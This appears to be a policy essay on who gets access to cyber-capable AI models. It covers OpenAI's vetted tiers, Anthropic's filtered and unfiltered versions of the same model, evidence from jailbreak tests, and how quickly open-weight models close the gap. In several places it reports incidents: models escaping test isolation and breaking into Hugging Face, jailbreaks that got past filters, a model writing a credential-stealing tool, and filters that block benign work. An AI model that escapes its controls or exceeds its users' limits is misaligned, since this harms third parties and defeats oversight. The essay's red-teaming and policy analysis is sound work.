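| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Typical work |
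|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models, including Astra, with the usual misuse filters | Secure code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but the usual filters on Astra | Analysing malware, ranking reported flaws, responding to break-ins |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on Astra and other recent models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Writing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks to test defences |

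The gap between Blue and Red is much larger than the gap between Standard and Blue, at least for dangerous requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of how often its models would carry out advanced tasks such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with Standard access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The tests measured whether the models would comply with the requests, not how well OpenAI chooses its customers.

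Individuals cannot currently apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. An independent researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious may therefore be unable to get one through Red. For the most dangerous functions, OpenAI's programme is closer to restricted sale than Matin's remark suggests. It differs from restricted sale mainly in that any organisation with a suitable defensive purpose can apply, whether or not it runs critical infrastructure.

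Many small defenders may not need a special tier. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes the model found 13 problems, including an outdated code library and settings that let outsiders forge email from his address, and it then fixed them within an hour. Brockman is not a neutral or typical customer, but most small organisations have plenty of problems like these, and repairing them does not require a model that will write exploits.

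### What customers agree to

Customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* bans unauthorised access, stealing credentials or data, deploying malware, and helping sanctioned organisations or known malicious hackers. Customers may not resell access or build it into their own products without OpenAI's consent. Security companies that want to offer the models to their clients must go through a separate partner programme.

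OpenAI puts most of the legal risk on the customer. An organisation is responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and must report any suspected misuse immediately. If someone breaks the rules using those accounts and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. OpenAI can also suspend a customer at its discretion without a refund.

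These terms give companies a good reason to supervise their staff. They do less to protect victims, because the companies promise to compensate OpenAI, not the hospital whose systems went down. An unlimited promise from a small firm is also worth no more than the firm can pay.

OpenAI sets additional terms for government users. Their work must support an approved government mission, a government system, or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. OpenAI forbids offensive operations, including break-ins and sabotage, and contractors may use government access only for the approved work. The ban matters because some of the agencies with the best defenders also attack other countries' systems. But the ban is only a contract term, and a lab may find it awkward to investigate an intelligence agency that is also an important customer.

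Governments now use the programme heavily. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

### The October blueprint and the "defender's window"

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, proposes policies to help cyber defenders. It argues that defenders are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which they can use advanced AI before equally dangerous tools become widely available. Others call a similar idea a head start.

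OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, companies that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products to the public, and users. It also asks governments to invest in cybersecurity, modernise old defences and strengthen public institutions. Some of the problems it lists, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, are decades old and would exist without AI.

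The duty on hosting companies matters because it could also cover businesses that run open-weight models for customers. OpenAI can expel someone from Daybreak, but that person can switch to another company's model. The proposal would do much less about an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes the window more precisely, with a chart showing the gap between the defences organisations have put in place and the capability widely available to attackers. On this definition, access to a model is not enough, because the window depends on how fast defenders use it to repair their systems. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people when it used its latest cyber models to find and fix flaws across the company, and few water utilities could do anything similar. OpenAI says the chart's curves are illustrative, so they are not evidence of how long the window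 will last.

### Where the checks can fail

Vetting thousands of people will let in some bad ones. If OpenAI admitted 5,000 individuals and was wrong about one in a thousand, five would have access for the wrong reasons. An identity check establishes who applicants are but reveals little about what they intend to do. OpenAI accepts in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Restricted sale has a similar problem, since Glasswing members can together approve thousands of users. Those users' employers, however, must run background checks.

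Honest customers can also lose control of their accounts. Physical security keys are a good defence against fake login pages and stolen passwords, and OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to adopt them. But a key offers little protection if an attacker takes over a computer on which the user has already signed in. One of OpenAI's own examples for GPT-5.6-Cyber is a request for a tool that gets around the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the tool, and the three less permissive options refused. Cookies often keep people signed in to websites, so a thief could use such a tool to enter accounts without a password or key.

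Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from approved network addresses, so a thief with a stolen access code would have to get inside the customer's network as well.

A professional who misuses a legitimate account is harder to stop, because authorised and unauthorised break-ins can involve identical commands. OpenAI mainly relies on task limits, monitoring and revocation to address this. The task limits on Blue seem strong, given the 2.0% completion rate, but those on Red are much weaker because customers need the model to attack things. For Red, OpenAI depends on automated monitors, later review of suspicious activity and comparison with intelligence about known hackers. It can then demand a new login, move the customer to a lower tier or close the account. These measures can limit the damage from an attack, but some may come too late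 to prevent one.

There is little public evidence on how well the monitoring works. OpenAI's launch announcements for GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber describe the controls but include no figures on how many misusers they have caught or missed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it was still developing better monitoring, which it planned to introduce in the following weeks.

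The labs' record of monitoring their own tests is discouraging. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers had similar incidents. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) say that developers did not detect most of these breaches until long afterwards because they had monitored the tests poorly. Monitoring thousands of outside professionals is a different task and should be harder, though the labs have presumably improved since.

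These incidents also show that identity checks are not always enough, because a model can exceed the limits set by an honest user. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Red customers get reduced safeguards too. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to address this risk by staying within the limits researchers set.

Supporters can reply that a criminal has little reason to join the programme. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where a dedicated team watches and blocks them, when they can remove the safety training from an open-weight model that is only a few months behind. This is plausible for ordinary criminals, but it is in tension with the idea of a defender's window. If frontier models are enough of an improvement to give defenders a real advantage, they should also be worth stealing, or lying to get, especially for a government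 with patient spies.

Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, had reviewed 65 open-source projects by the start of November, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. It had identified 1,885 possible issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. This work is useful because many small organisations rely on the same software. But specialists checked the findings and helped prepare the fixes, so the results are better evidence for giving the models to skilled teams than to every defender who can pass an identity check.

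## The case for selling to everyone

Other critics object to any list of approved customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants customers and competition to determine who uses which model. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, opposes both lists and heavy misuse filters. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, also defends open-weight models.

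### Attackers will get similar tools anyway

If attackers can soon get equal tools elsewhere, a restriction mainly holds back defenders. The R Street Institute thinks this is already happening. It points to CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, scored 66.6%. The institute also cites a test by Aisle, a startup that helps companies fix flaws. Aisle gave eight open-weight models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had found and showcased, and all eight spotted it. One of the models cost only 11 cents per million tokens.

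The Aisle test was much easier than the original task, because the models received the relevant code and did not have to search a whole operating system for it. Aisle also has a product to sell. Neither result provides much evidence about writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of the public models.

The Stimson Center expects open-weight models and foreign closed models to catch up soon, and it would rather use the remaining time for faster patching and sturdier systems. It criticizes the Trump administration for instead proposing to cut $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. That is a good criticism of the budget, but a lab can hold back a model without reducing CISA's funding. The center also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so it mostly objects to restriction as a long-term policy.

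Saxe claims instead that attackers were never short of zero-days. In Saxe's experience, testers hired to break into a company's network succeed alarmingly often. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding criminals back, AI should have caused a surge in breaches, and Saxe saw no sign of one when writing about the US government's order in June. By November, though, the UK's cyber agency and several security companies were tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks, according to CyberScoop. The rise doesn't prove that a shortage of zero-days had been holding criminals back, since AI can speed up other parts of an attack, but it weakens Saxe's argument, which relied on the absence of a surge.

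### Defence improves through wide use

Suppose a bank and a criminal have the same model. The R Street Institute argues that the bank has the advantage, because it can continuously scan its own source code and permanently fix the flaws it finds. This is probably true of software the bank wrote itself, but much of what a bank runs comes from other companies, and the bank has to wait for them to patch it.

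Saxe argues that nobody yet knows how to turn a frontier model into reliable defensive work. I think this would be the best argument for wide access if the debate were about research policy.

Saxe hopes that each human engineer will eventually have a hundred AI agents that find bugs, notice bad settings and help people repair them. Someone has to build these systems, so Saxe wants graduate students, open-source hobbyists and ordinary security engineers at thousands of companies to have the models. Academics did much of the early work on fuzzing and on generating exploits automatically. A lab cannot easily get the same benefit by limiting access to a list of approved users, because it would have to choose them before they had their ideas.

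Saxe also argues from history. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. Later, people worried about Metasploit, a free toolkit of working exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools installed. Saxe says those who argued that such tools help defenders more than attackers won each time because they were right. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, also compares the June order to the encryption fight, according to Scientific American.

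Encryption is a poor comparison for AI cyber capabilities because its main use is to protect data. Metasploit is closer, but most of its exploits use known flaws that defenders can patch, whereas a model that finds zero-days can produce attacks for which no patch exists. Saxe accepts that it may one day make sense to restrict access to a frontier model, and promises to say so if the evidence supports it.

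### Access lists favour large firms

The R Street Institute also objects on economic grounds. When a lab or a regulator picks the customers, large and well-known companies tend to get in first. Project Glasswing favoured such companies, and many of them were also among the first to get GPT-5.5-Cyber. The institute expects firms to respond by moving money from research into lawyers, lobbyists and public relations, which startups can't afford. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, which fits that prediction.

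The objection is weaker against OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which any organisation with a suitable defensive purpose can apply to join. Giving large software makers access first also makes sense, because their patches reach the most people. General release would still leave small firms at a disadvantage, since large companies can pay to run the model far more often.

### One model sold in two forms

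A lab can sell a model to everyone and use misuse filters to try to restrict its most dangerous functions to a few customers. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model, with some of the filters lifted for Mythos. Mythos customers need Anthropic's approval but pay the same price as Fable customers, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

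The filters rely heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes two stages. The first checks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. If it finds any, a second classifier decides whether to block the request. If the request is blocked, the customer gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as unable to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse some requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

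With the filters on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model, while Mythos 5 is far ahead at developing exploits. But Fable still has the capability behind the filters. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that filters slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop the most determined ones.

Customers also have to trust the lab to tell them what it filters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research. It dropped the secrecy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

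Anthropic kept the two-version design for its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and lowered the price to $8 and $40 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that business customers without approval for Mythos can still use it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks repairs. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without direct use of the unfiltered model.

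### Where security work ends and programming begins

A filter has to draw a line between dangerous security work and ordinary programming, and critics doubt that anyone can draw it cleanly. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; authorised break-ins; finding flaws that other public models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
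| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The mistakes are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

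At launch the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users ran into them constantly. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post that touched on security. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

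The two-version design lets us measure this cost, because any difference between the versions must come from the filters. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) cites a comparison that Anthropic published in September. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cyber filters interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

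Anthropic has since reduced how much its filters block. Fable 5.1's filters allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's technical report. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, and the company says its protection is just as strong. Anthropic took the same approach in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it first blocked almost all biology questions to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months, then cut these blocks by about 85%.

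The critics are right that the line is blurred, but a lab can redraw it as its classifiers improve. Redrawing it helps programmers more than it helps professional security testers, because Fable still blocks exploit writing and authorised break-ins, which are a normal part of a tester's job.

### How well the filters have held

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its filters. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. SC Media reports the results of the tests that Anthropic and outside groups ran before the June launch:

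- When testers made no attempt to get around the filters, Fable 5 blocked every offensive cyber task.
- An automated attacker with up to 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple.
- A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attempts worked on specific, simpler tasks.
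- Trajectory Labs needed five days to exploit a Firefox flaw, using Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of Fable's filters.
- AISI found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two days it could also get the model to take some harmful actions in several steps, but not to complete a long attack.

AISI called its results interim and warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the filters' strength, but its test is probably the best guide to what a capable attacker could do. A hostile government could spend months trying to get past the filters, and it would not report what it found. The public contest is better evidence about casual misuse, which the filters seem to stop well.

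After the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past the filters. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one. This finding led the US government to order the restrictions that took both models offline in June. When Anthropic investigated, it found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

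Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts largely agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The security expert Alex Stamos said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Dozens of specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". According to CyberScoop, they said Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

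Anthropic responded by training another classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this known technique, not any that remain unreported. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It also says US government researchers tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objects that defenders now have to move more slowly than attackers. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports similar user complaints about coding and basic biology questions. A bypass that gave attackers almost nothing new had led to a worse model for honest customers. If governments react to every reported bypass this way, labs will have a strong reason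 to block too much.

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 to prevent such overreactions. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives attackers nothing they could not already get from other tools. One of the company's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover Log4Shell would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because security scanners detect the flaw. By the same logic, a lab should loosen its filters as other public models catch up.

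### The November pause

In June Anthropic described its filters as "now robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason, which was that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

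Some coverage conflated this with Anthropic's decision to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and protect its files from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) separates the two decisions and notes that all the current models, including Fable 5.2, remain on sale. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards to speed up the safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

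The June and November statements are consistent. A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts may be good enough for a model that can crash a server, but not for one that can take over a hardened network. As models improve, the filters have to improve to keep the expected harm the same.

This is a problem for anyone who wants general release, with filters as the safeguard, to be permanent. Anthropic has more experience than most labs of selling a dangerous model this way, and it decided that its filters were not ready for its next models. It could presumably have launched them with very broad filters and narrowed those later, as it did in biology. Its decision to wait suggests it was worried about people getting around the filters, which blocking more topics would not necessarily prevent.

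The pause is weaker evidence against Saxe and the R Street Institute, because their case never depended on good filters. They think defenders gain more than attackers from wide access and therefore lose more from each month of delay. Amodei (2026) instead argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. If Amodei is right, supporters of selling to everyone have to make their case again for each new model.

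### Open weights

Publishing a model's files goes further than general release because it removes both the filters and the monitoring. The evidence about Fable's filters is therefore no reason to think that doing so is safe.

The Stimson Center replies that the danger will arise whether or not American labs publish their models, because developers elsewhere will release comparable ones. Restricting open models would reduce American influence abroad, because many countries prefer these models, which are cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs. It would also hurt research, since scientists can reproduce one another's work more easily when they have the same model.

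Open weights also have a practical advantage for defenders, who can run the model on their own machines. A bank can then use the model without sending a lab a list of its unpatched flaws. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic announced in June that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days. Both models were also suddenly switched off that month, and a lab or a government cannot do that to a model running on a defender's own machines.

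The center adds that openness lets a large community find and fix problems. This works well for open-source software because people can read the code. A model's files consist of billions of numbers, which researchers can study but can't read like code. They may find ways to make the model safer, but they can't make people who already downloaded the old version switch to the new one.

The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway is strongest for a model that is already behind the frontier. If criminals can already use something equally good, publishing the model adds little danger and gives defenders a cheap tool they control. The claim is much weaker for the newest models. Even if an equally capable open model is certain to appear within a year, defenders can use the time until then to patch their systems, and a lab that published its best model today would deprive them of that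 time.

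## How long restricted sale keeps the capability from attackers

Anthropic began restricting Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within weeks OpenAI was selling the public a model that was about as good at attacking networks, though with misuse filters. By the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that wrote exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview and had safeguards that barely worked. The head start in writing exploits therefore lasted a little under five months. Tests that cover a wider range of hacking skills suggest a head start of six or seven months.

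Five months is long enough to patch a lot of software but not all of it. The head start could also end much sooner if attackers steal the capability, copy it or gain unauthorized access to it.

### A rival lab releases an equal model

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network as often as the original Mythos Preview did. On 23 June, two weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Over the summer, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had by then finished AISI's company-network simulation, the two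 most reliable in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

A rival lab can catch up in weeks. Attackers gained less from this than the scores suggest, because the institutes tested the American models with their filters switched off. Someone who buys such a model has to get past the filters while the lab monitors how it is used. The head start could end if even one frontier lab neither restricts its model nor filters it well.

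Good filters would also reduce the protection that restricted sale adds. Suppose Anthropic had sold a filtered Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Some attackers would have found jailbreaks, and the rest would have had to wait for an open-weight model, as they had to under restricted sale. Restricted sale prevents only the harm that the jailbreakers would have done. That harm could have been large in April, when by Anthropic's account no lab had strong enough filters, but it should shrink as filters improve.

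The best models are now much more capable than Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their filters off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A lab that restricts each new model can therefore give defenders a new head start each time. But once attackers have a model as good as Mythos Preview, they can exploit the flaws it could exploit in April that remain unpatched, however good the defenders' newer tools are.

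### An open-weight model catches up

Open-weight models are a more serious threat to the head start, because their makers can't monitor or withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for a newer one, using an index from Epoch AI.

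| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's network simulation | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's network simulation | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
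| GLM-5.3 (August) | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of about early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks are 70 problems at four levels of difficulty, and each model got five attempts at each problem. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to be narrowing. AISI gives less weight to its network simulations because there are fewer of them than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled because it was weak at hacking or at long-term planning. It also made no special effort to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

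The lag on cyber tests is longer than the lag on general benchmarks, which Epoch AI puts at an average of four months since January 2026. An estimate of the head start based on general benchmarks will therefore probably be too low.

Open-weight models seem to take even longer to catch up at writing exploits. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, it did better than GLM-5.2 but did not achieve full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. So three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, open-weight models still largely lacked the skill that best justified the restriction. But Kimi K3 did finish the network simulation in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

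Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, AISI's longest runs on its network simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can partly make up for using a weaker model by running it many more times.

### GLM-5.3

The gap in exploit writing narrowed quickly. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company considered it dangerous enough to hold back the model's files for two weeks while selected security partners used it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the files under an MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and modify them.

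Z.ai also restricted access to its model, but only for two weeks. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools.

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). Kimi K3 had scored 32%, and the top American models averaged 76.2% in July, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Outside testers broadly confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least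 once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and write that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's filtered models. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) describes GLM-5.3's result as near but not equal to Mythos Preview's.

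Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from alarm about a free competitor. Epoch AI's index also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up, since a lag of six or seven months from August goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but weaker at the rest of an attack, such as moving through a network without getting stuck. In that case, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview at every part of an attack in about October or November.

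Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of what GLM-5.3 can do. It tests whether the model can build attacks during the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, including fixes that it has not yet shipped. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only what was public when each version of Firefox came out.

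Attacks developed with a model hosted by Z.ai and other companies succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. Opening the malicious web page would have let the attacker steal a file from the user. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw identified from a fix that had not yet shipped with a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

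An attacker no longer needs a restricted model for this kind of work, but a criminal could not have done all this for $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, and a similar amount on Chrome, which they never broke into. GLM-5.3 had to get past the protections that stop a web page from reading a user's files, whereas Anthropic's best-known Firefox test of Mythos Preview, in April, left out the browser's sandbox.

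Defenders get open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a sceptic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Theft, copying and intruders

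Someone who stole the files of a restricted model would have the whole capability at once, without filters or monitoring. Nobody knows how long such a theft usually takes, because a competent thief, especially a government, would keep it secret. Intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools they tried hard to protect. Restricting sales does little to prevent theft, since the files normally stay on servers the lab controls, however many customers it has. But the risk of theft means that a lab should treat five months as closer to the most it can hope for than to the average.

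Copying is slower but harder to prevent. A developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes an April White House memorandum saying that unauthorised copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic thinks this is no longer consistently true and gives the cyber skills of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

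Some researchers suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. If they are right, the copy appeared about two months after GPT-5.5. But CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities below those of Opus 4.8, and it matched models from February on AISI's short tasks. A developer can apparently copy a model in two months and still be four months or more behind on hacking.

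The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. A plausible reason is that public models refuse to write exploits, so their answers contain few to learn from. If so, restricted sale would slow copying, because only vetted customers would see the most useful answers. GLM-5.3 shows the limit of this protection, since a model that practises on real cyber tasks and learns from what works doesn't need another model's answers.

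Intruders got access to Mythos before others copied its capability. Just Security reported that a group had got in through one of Anthropic's vendors by May, which puts the first known leak within two months of launch. The route matters as much as the date, because a count of member organisations left out the suppliers whose staff and systems Anthropic also had to trust. Such a leak ends defenders' head start over one group, and perhaps only until Anthropic notices. A spy agency that went undetected could keep its access for much longer.

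### Whether attackers needed Mythos in the first place

If older models could already do what Mythos Preview did, there was no head start to protect. The main evidence that they could is Aisle's test of open-weight models, but that test was easier than the original task because Aisle gave the models the relevant code.

An attacker who doesn't know where a flaw is could cut a large program into small pieces and feed each one to a cheap model, but would then have to check many false alarms. In Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan said the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving it led to a real exploit, and that Mythos reportedly did both on its own. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might get comparable results, but only with more technical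 skill, careful prompting and better tools.

A skilled team could probably have found some of the same flaws in April. Mythos Preview reduced the skill required, so restricting it did more to hold back unskilled attackers than skilled ones. This is a little uncomfortable for supporters of restricted sale, because the most skilled attackers include the governments they worry about most.

### Anthropic's forecast, six months later

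Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up in 6 to 12 months, and the six-month mark fell on 2 December. Anthropic also warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI had clearly caught up by December, and had arguably matched Mythos Preview before Anthropic made the forecast. Less than three months after the forecast, Z.ai released a model that was nearly as capable and had weak safeguards. If a near-equal counts, the alarming part of the forecast therefore came true early. The word "many" is harder to defend, since Kimi K3 fell well short in July. Moonshot planned to publish the files of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. Based on early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

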